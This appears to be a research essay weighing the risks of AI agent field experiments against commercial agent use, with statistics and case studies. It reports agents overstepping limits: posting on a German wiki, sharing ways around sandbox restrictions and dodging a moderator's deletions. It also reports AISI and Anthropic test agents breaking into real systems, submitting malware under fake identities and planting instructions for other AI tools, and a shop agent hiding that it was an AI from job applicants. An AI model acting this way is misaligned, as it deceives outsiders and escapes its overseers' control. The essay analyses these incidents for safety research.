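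The view depends on D, the harm that an experiment prevents. A useful finding can prevent more harm when commercial agents cause more of it. In the first invented example, commercial agents caused $1 million of expected harm a year and 200 research runs added $2,000. Those runs offset their own harm if the findings let companies prevent 0.2% of a year's commercial harm. If the runs have only a one in ten chance of finding anything useful, the fix has to prevent 2%. If companies would also have found the same flaw three months later anyway, the fix has to prevent 8% of the harm in those three months.

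### Why ordinary use teaches little

A company that provides agents sees a lot of activity but often only part of what happened. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is also a poor way to find harm to third parties, because someone who receives an unwanted email from an agent is not part of the conversation, and the user who had it sent may be happy.

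OpenAI also checks agents' actions in what it considers consequential contexts, such as transfers of sensitive data and destructive changes. Its *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, warns that these checks "can miss issues". An agent's thank-you note to a stranger would probably not count as consequential. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company that made the model does not see what the model does.

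Customers know more about their own agents' failures but have little reason to publish them. A firm that admits its agent misled people may face lawsuits and lose business. It is hard to say how often firms withhold failures, because unreported ones can't be counted.

Public reports also tend to leave out the number of runs that went well. When Summer Yue described how her agent began deleting her inbox, readers could not tell how many other agents had sorted an inbox without trouble. An experiment can record the uneventful runs too, which is how we know that AI Village's operators stepped in over the treatment of outsiders during four goals out of 16.

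Short laboratory tests do not replace field experiments. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some behaviours appear only over time, for example when a model has long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions.

Commercial use involves many more agent-days than experiments do. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 agent-days, an experiment of 300 agent-days has about a 0.3% chance of producing it. Society will probably learn about such rare disasters from commercial use whether or not researchers run experiments. The argument for experiments is more convincing for failures that are common under particular conditions, such as when an agent pursues a vague goal for weeks.

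Companies can also learn by supervising their own use of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that limited, monitored internal use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. This supports the claim that realistic use reveals things that tests do not. But OpenAI found the behaviour without a field experiment, so experiments and uncontrolled use are not the only two ways to learn.

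### The German wiki episode

In September 2026, outside researchers reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers counted roughly 18,000 agent posts, about 17,000 of them on DSEwiki. The agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

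The agents used the wiki as a message board while working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They shared answers, links and ways around the restrictions on their sandbox. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that OpenAI had intended those restrictions to stop the agents from posting to the internet.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reported that the researchers found the posts while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. The earlier dates in the table come from SiliconANGLE and a timeline by Willison.

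| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents post test links on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting on DSEwiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| June 16 | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names that begin with ZZZ |
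| June 21 | Someone using OpenAI's own network browses the site |
| June 22 | The editing stops |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
| September 4 | The researchers publish their report |
| September 5 | OpenAI comments publicly |

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers took the visits from OpenAI's network as a sign that its staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the posts about eleven weeks before the public did. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

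Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's statement in full. OpenAI wrote that it had treated misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developers intended, "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. It had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face the next day because it handled that as a security incident, but it considered the wiki posts similar to misalignment it had already described. It conceded that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

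This distinction makes some sense. Publishing every odd action by every test agent would make the important ones hard to find, and the wiki had few active users to harm. But the distinction also left OpenAI to decide alone whether to tell the public about thousands of unsanctioned posts on somebody else's website.

Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to regulators, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the episode did not clearly fit either category.

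On September 16, twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI released a voluntary reporting framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to the headline of *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Public pressure probably helped prompt OpenAI to disclose these further incidents.

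### How far the episode supports the case for experiments

The episode shows how much outsiders rely on luck to learn about agents they do not run. The researchers could rebuild the deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history. If the agents had exchanged the same messages by email, they would have left no public trace.

Even a public trace gave outsiders limited information. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually cannot tell who ran them.

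Public incident records can be inaccurate as well as incomplete. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the episode to May 2023, three years too early. A second entry on the same episode, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates it to spring 2024. Anyone using these entries to tally incidents by year would count the episode twice, both times in the wrong year.

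Companies can let outsiders investigate after an incident, but the companies set the terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted three investigators to its premises for a total of six days. David Krueger, a professor who studies AI safety, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Researchers who run their own field experiment hold the logs and can publish them without anyone's permission. Willison used AI Village's public logs to trace the email sent to Rob Pike within a day or so, while outsiders needed months to find the wiki posts.

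However, the wiki agents were not commercial products. According to Nolan, they were working on evaluation tasks that OpenAI had set, so these were research runs. Ars Technica thought the runs were probably tests of hacking ability, while SiliconANGLE described web searches. OpenAI's statement does not specify the tasks.

This weakens the case for experiments in two ways. First, research exposed the public to these agents, so it is a source of uncontrolled exposure as well as a remedy for it. Second, OpenAI was assessing the agents but published nothing specific about the wiki until outsiders did. The benefits claimed for experiments depend on a commitment to publish, which a field experiment may not include. It may also lack the promised comparison, as AI Village's kindness experiment did.

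Better reporting rules could also provide some of this knowledge without exposing anyone new to risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm but did not. A rule that broad would be more likely to cover a case like the wiki. It would still depend on someone noticing the event, and it would not show how an agent behaves in a set-up no one has tried.

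### Do people object to experiments as such?

Defenders of field experiments can point out that people may condemn a small experiment because it is an experiment, yet object less when companies release new agents to millions of people. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern outside AI.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a decision-maker who introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which worked better. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

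In the first study's scenario, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections. Participants rated how appropriate each decision was, giving an average of 3.93 to printing safety precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 to putting them on posters, and only 2.74 to running an experiment that compared the two. The researchers found weaker effects in most of the other fields they tested, and none for basic income. The table gives the share of participants who rated each decision inappropriate in five of these scenarios.

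| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Participants' reasons were inconsistent. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues sorted the written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

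Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn objected to the statistics in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), using the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that hands out the two at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The same reasoning could also explain the results in the table. For autonomous vehicles, the objections to the two policies add up to 30.5%, more than the 28% who objected to the experiment.

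The critics argue that the fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so the critics estimated the paired ratings from the original data and a new survey. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. The critics did not reanalyse the hospital scenario, but they objected to the design of its experiment, in which the director knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason.

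The same three researchers found a similar result in six studies of their own, described in *Critical condition* (2020). When participants accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, though less strongly than the policy.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them, so each person's ratings could be compared directly. In four of the five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below even their less-liked policy. The exception was autonomous vehicles, where the experiment scored 3.62 and the less-liked policy scored 3.31. Across all five scenarios, 24% objected to the experiment without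 objecting to either policy. The experiment was ranked worst of the three by 44% of participants and best by 37%.

Later replications did not end the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reported one direct replication and six with changed wording, platforms or countries. Across 5,200 participants in total, it found too little evidence of a general aversion. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the direct replication had reproduced the effect, and that the other six had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which change had made it disappear.

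The effect therefore seems real in some scenarios, but it is unclear how far it extends. It failed the stricter test in the autonomous vehicle scenario, which is the closest of these to AI agents.

Even a limited aversion to experiments could affect policy. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, reports that the agencies found it easier to introduce untested programmes on a large scale than to phase them in so that researchers could study them, partly because politicians wanted to show they were acting. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) found that when they told Dutch politicians what voters thought of policy experiments, the politicians adjusted their own stated opinions to match.

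### Whether the comparison with policy trials holds for agents

The policy trials in these studies differ from most agent field experiments in what happens if nobody runs them. Suppose a company is about to give 1,000 customers agent A, which has a 2% chance of harming each of them, so the expected number of harmed customers is 20. If a trial gives half the customers agent B instead, and B is equally risky, the expected number is still 20. The trial adds no risk, because every customer would have received an equally risky agent anyway. If B has a 3% chance of harm, the trial adds five expected harmed customers.

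AI Village's kindness experiment did not replace any commercial use of agents, so its harm added to the harm from commercial deployment. Its agents also pursued an unusual goal with few approvals, a combination the recipients had never accepted from anyone. Someone can tolerate commercial agents and object to this experiment without contradiction.

Many people may also dislike unsolicited agent emails whoever sends them. The writer of AI Weirdness complained about emails from a private person's agent, with no sign that an experiment was involved. This fits *Critical condition*, which found that people object to an experiment when they object to something in it. None of these studies asked about AI agents, so some critics of AI Village may also have been reacting to the word "experiment".

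Meyer and colleagues' argument applies when a company is going to deploy an agent anyway and people would accept either version. For example, a company whose agents already send emails for customers could require approval before each message for a random half of those customers, then compare complaints from recipients. Nobody would face an agent with fewer controls than before, and the company would learn whether approvals reduce harm to third parties.

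## How experimental agents differ from commercial ones

Most field experiments deploy a new agent instead of comparing two versions of an existing product. The more closely that agent resembles commercial agents already in use, the more useful the commercial record is for judging the experiment's risk. The differences that matter are how long the agent works unattended, whether a human approves its actions, whether it can take irreversible actions, what money and accounts it can use, how broad its goal is, what safeguards it has, and whether the public can use the same model.

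### What Anthropic measured in commercial use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains some of the most detailed public figures on commercial agents. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Staff could not inspect the data by hand because of privacy limits, so they had Claude classify each call.

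Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Even small percentages represent many actions in a sample this large. About 200,000 of the calls came from agents with no visible safeguard, and about 8,000 actions looked irreversible. The percentages don't show how often an agent did something irreversible with no human involved. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, this would happen in about 0.2% of calls, or about 2,200 in the sample. The true figure could be close to zero if people check irreversible actions most carefully, or as high as 0.8% if they check none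 of them.

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works alone by timing each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that users had also begun to trust the tool with more.

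New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This is sensible for code, which a programmer can test and undo before anyone else sees it. It works less well for an email to a stranger, because the user can't recall the message by interrupting after it is sent.

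People were also less involved in complex work, taking part in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Field experiments usually resemble the complex tasks.

Anthropic lists several limits to the study. It covers one company's models, and the API data show single actions without the sequence they belong to. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests with no real target.

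Anthropic left out groups of similar actions that came from only a few customers. This is the most important limit on comparing its results with experiments, because giving an agent a bank account and a vague goal may be unusual enough to be excluded.

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this does not replace the February figures because it doesn't show how long the agent works unattended. Both studies end before OpenAI began selling its persistent agents, so the average commercial agent of late 2026 probably works for longer, and with less supervision, than the February figures suggest.

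### Project Vend

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the idea behind Project Vend as letting an agent run a business with no human input. The actual set-up was more restricted.

In the first phase, in 2025, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web and keep notes. Its goal was broad, but it could hardly reach anyone outside Anthropic and Andon Labs. According to Anthropic, Claudius's tool for emailing wholesalers could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the shelves.

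Most of the mistakes made by the agent, Claudius, cost the shop money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On March 31 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, and the next morning it said it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. The same confusion could have damaged somebody else's business if Claudius had had a real email account and a real supplier.

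In the second phase, Anthropic ran its agent, Claudius, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists the agent's new tools, including a web browser, a customer database and a way to create payment links. Anthropic added no new safeguards against people who tried to manipulate the agent. But it still withheld a payment interface, so Claudius had to go through a person before buying anything.

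Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, whose approval was needed for financial decisions. This agent was a weak safeguard because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. It approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it denied. Commercial products can have the same weakness, so knowing that an agent has "at least one safeguard" reveals little about how well the safeguard works.

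Employees caught some of the agents' errors in conversation. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere, and by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company intervened regularly. When a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language algorithms, one agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer rejected it before it was sent. AI Village had no such review when its agent wrote to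 Rob Pike.

The customers made these shops harder to run than many ordinary ones. On most days, several people at each site tried to trick the agent. One persuaded it to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. These attempts probably made the error rate much higher than a similar commercial agent's, but the people exposed to the errors knew they were dealing with an AI system and had often provoked the errors themselves.

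### Shops with employees and suppliers

Andon Labs said in a post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. For a harder test, the company then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of it.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press accounts of Luna, an AI agent that was given $100,000, a corporate credit card, internet access and the task of opening a physical store. By September, $60,000 was left. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone.

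Luna interacted with people who had not chosen to deal with an AI system. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna did not initially tell job applicants that it was an AI, and disclosed this only when pressed, for example when an applicant asked it to turn on its camera. It treated suppliers the same way. An applicant has more at stake than someone buying a snack from an office fridge.

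Accounts differ on how much control people kept. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says the agent makes most daily decisions alone and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs steps in only when a decision is illegal or unethical. But an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions.

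The post is the weakest of these sources because models can be wrong about their own set-up. For example, an earlier Andon Labs agent described in detail a purchasing script that did not exist.

The dismissal of an employee in August 2026 shows how hard it is to measure autonomy, because Luna formally recommended it but people prompted the recommendation and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, but then forgot it, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) adds that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". A manager who got that message from the owner would know what answer was expected. Andon Labs' staff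 then reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

Luna probably handled routine matters largely alone, while people reviewed decisions with legal consequences. It is also unclear which model Luna used, because The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star names Claude Opus 4.8.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a budget of $21,000 and brief instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

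Mona, the AI agent running a Stockholm café, bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, apparently because records of earlier orders had dropped out of the text it could process at once. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026). In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

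Buying unwanted gloves and eggs cost Andon Labs money but did no obvious harm to the suppliers. A budget limits this kind of loss, but not harm that requires no spending, such as misleading a job applicant.

The table compares the shops with the commercial use that Anthropic studied.

| | Commercial use in Anthropic's study | Project Vend, second phase | San Francisco shop and Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
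| Unattended work | Median coding turn of 45 seconds, with 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes | Sometimes all night | Most daily decisions, by Luna's account |
| Human approval | Some human involvement in up to 73% of tool calls | Every purchase | Review of the dismissal; unclear for routine orders |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% of tool calls | Few without a person's help | Job interviews, orders and a dismissal |
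| Money and accounts | Varies by customer | Shop funds, but no payment interface | $100,000 and a credit card; $21,000 |
| Goal | Often a specific coding task | Run a profitable shop | Open and run a business |
| Safeguards | At least one in 80% of tool calls | A human buyer, but no new filters | Human intervention in illegal or unethical decisions |
| Publicly released model | Yes | Yes | Claude and Gemini models; reports differ on which Claude |

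The row on unattended work would be fairer if it counted how many consequential actions an agent can take before a person has a chance to stop it. Comparing a 45-minute coding turn with the months that a shop stays open would be wrong, because a shop agent also stops after each small job and a programmer may use the same coding agent for months. By the count of actions, Project Vend allowed little autonomy in purchasing, since every order went through a person. The later shops allowed more, though it is hard to say how much.

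### The least supervised commercial agents

The commercial agents that most resemble experimental ones are easy to miss in averages. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated groups of similar tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for acting more independently of human instructions. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Agents that watched email and alerted people to urgent messages scored 7.5. Only a few groups combined high autonomy with high risk.

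Private users can give agents more access than this. Bruce Schneier received an email from a self-described agent that described its server and wallet. If the description was accurate, that agent had wider access than Claudius, which could not send real email in its first phase or pay for anything in its second.

Companies have also begun to offer set-ups like Luna's. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, which lets people hand a business over to persistent agents with email, phone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot quotes the company as wanting to make possible "many more real-world experiments across many more domains". A shop owner who signs up would therefore be both a customer and a participant in an experiment. Pion opened with a waitlist, so its launch did not show that such agents were already common.

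An experiment can be riskier than the average commercial agent but safer than the most autonomous ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 99% of commercial agents work under close supervision and cause one harmful event per million agent-days, while the other 1% work almost unsupervised and cause one per 1,000. An experiment that causes one per 2,000 would then have about 45 times the average commercial rate, but half the rate of the almost unsupervised agents.

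| Comparison group | Harmful events per agent-day | The experiment's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all commercial agents | About 1 in 91,000 | About 45 times as high |
| Least supervised 1% | 1 in 1,000 | Half as high |

The experiment is 45 times as dangerous as commercial use but safer than some agents that people already run. Whichever comparison a critic or defender chooses, the experiment adds 0.15 expected events over 300 agent-days.

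The defender's comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it likens the experiment to the most dangerous group of commercial agents. In this example, the least supervised 1% of agents cause about 91% of all commercial harm.

### A matching test

Commercial use can still help researchers estimate an experiment's risk if they compare the experiment with similar commercial agents. The argument that an experiment adds little risk because commercial agents are common holds only where agents with the same model, safeguards, permissions and goals are already widely used.

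The differences that matter are those that leave an experimental agent less restricted than its commercial counterpart in a way that could cause harm. No two set-ups are identical, so requiring an exact match would rule out every comparison. A difference that makes the experiment safer does not weaken the argument that it adds no risk beyond commercial deployment. Claudius, for example, could not pay for anything by itself, so its risk from unauthorised purchases should be lower than that of a similar agent with a credit card.

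A defender of field experiments has to show that commercial agents commonly have the same combination of features, not just that each feature is common. Suppose one agent in ten can send email, one in ten can spend money, one in ten works for weeks without approvals, and one in ten has an open-ended goal. If these features are independent, only one agent in 10,000 has all four. They probably occur together more often than that, since someone who grants an agent one freedom may well grant it another. Still, knowing how common each feature is doesn't show that many agents have all four.

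The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how wide the use has to be. Suppose researchers plan to run one shop agent for 150 days and want to be 95% confident that the chance of a particular disaster is below 1%. Then 150 × 3/n has to be less than 0.01, so they need more than 45,000 comparable agent-days without the disaster. That is equivalent to about 123 similar shops open for a full year, far more than Andon Labs has run.

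AI Village's agents resemble commercial ones in using released models with their cybersecurity safeguards on, but they have open-ended goals and rarely need approval, which is less common in products. The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café are harder to compare with commercial deployments, because few agents had the authority to hire people and run a business when the shop and café opened.

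An experiment that fails the test may still be safe, but researchers need a reason other than the commercial record to show it. Project Vend had one, since it limited its agent in ways that reduced the risk regardless of whether companies had ever sold agents. Its first phase kept the agent away from real suppliers, and its second put a person between the agent and each purchase.

An unreleased model has no commercial counterpart. Nobody outside the developer and its partners has run it, so n is zero and the rule sets no limit on its rate of harm. An older model's record may give some guidance, but only if the new model behaves similarly, and researchers are often testing whether it does.

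The same is true of a released model with its filters switched off. When customers used the filtered version, the filters stopped some harmful actions. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, removing it makes such actions 100 times as frequent, even if the model does not change.

Experimental agents can be configured differently from commercial ones. In its July 2026 test, AISI used models in configurations that it says were not commercially available, so the safety record of ordinary products was a poor guide to what would happen.

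AISI also notes that such configurations had been common practice in frontier evaluations. Those earlier tests could in principle provide a different comparison group. But there are far fewer tests than commercial runs, and AISI has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### How capability changes the answer

An experiment can become riskier without any change to its design. AISI had judged that giving its test agents internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models. It admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

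An old judgement can quickly go out of date. Suppose a test has an expected harm of $1,000 and produces knowledge worth $10,000. If both the chance of harm and its severity double with each new generation of models, the expected harm quadruples each time.

| Model generation | Expected harm | Worth running? |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | Yes |
| Second | $4,000 | Yes |
| Third | $16,000 | No |
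| Fourth | $64,000 | No |

The researchers' judgement was right for two generations. If they simply repeat the test with the fourth, the expected harm is more than six times the value of the knowledge gained. If the earlier runs went well, they would have had no accident to learn from.

A more capable agent may make fewer careless mistakes and still do more damage when it pursues a goal by means its operators did not foresee. Anthropic found that the newer models in Project Vend were much better at finding products and setting reasonable prices, but were still too eager to please. Success at ordinary tasks is therefore a poor reason to relax the limits on an agent.

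The commercial baseline also changes as more capable models are released. A model that is unreleased in March may have millions of users by September, so an experiment that failed the matching test in March could pass it six months later. Researchers who can wait may be able to use the record of commercial use that builds up in the meantime.

If researchers waited until a set-up was in wide use, they would learn about its risks only after the public had faced them. They also have little reason to study set-ups that have become routine. Andon Labs stopped using vending machines as a test once the best models could run them easily, and moved to a shop with employees. Experiments that move on to newer set-ups in this way will keep failing the matching test, because those set-ups are not yet in wide use.

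## How often research runs and commercial agents cause harm

Researchers whose set-up fails the matching test can still estimate its risk from incidents in earlier research runs. Several organisations published counts of such incidents in 2026, but nearly all the counts come from tests of hacking ability, not field experiments. There are many individual reports of harm by commercial agents, but apparently no published rate.

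### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In its July 2026 test, AISI ran seven models on a new simulated network and an existing one to compare the two networks. Internet access was deliberately on and cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, apparently because it mistook the project for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the change and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the change. In other actions, agents tried to plant instructions that outsiders' AI coding tools might follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6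 Sol took two of the 19 actions. Both involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network, and OpenAI notes that the task required neither action.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. In one case, according to the technical report quoted by Willison, a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in a sealed environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The agents also took up the time of maintainers and GitHub staff, which would count as harm by the standard that critics applied to AI Village's emails.

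AISI gives the number of runs for only two of the seven models, but the rest of the table follows from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5 looks about seven times as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would do at least this well only about one time in 60.

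The runs were not independent, because later agents used what an earlier one had left on GitHub. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its single bad run, reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. In the extreme case that none of the other nine bad runs would have gone wrong without that agent, the test contains one independent failure in 122 runs, or 0.8%. The published counts don't show whether the rate for an agent working in isolation is closer to 0.8% or 8.2%.

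A faulty prompt also raised the rate by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went beyond that scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Anthropic's review and the choice of denominator

In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In four of the six, a model attacked the same company, whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials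 from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping, and it ended up inside a third party's system.

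AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the British test was, because the two rates count different kinds of runs. All 122 of AISI's runs had open internet access by design. Anthropic counted every run that might have had access and did not publish how many did. If only 73 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, six bad runs would give the same 8.2%.

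The two organisations also counted different events. AISI counted any action outside the agreed scope, including failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system. At most one event in AISI's test, the brief access to the outsider's sealed environment, would meet Anthropic's standard, a rate of less than 1% of runs.

The incident rate in Anthropic's own figures depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four.

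| What Anthropic searched | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs that might have had internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
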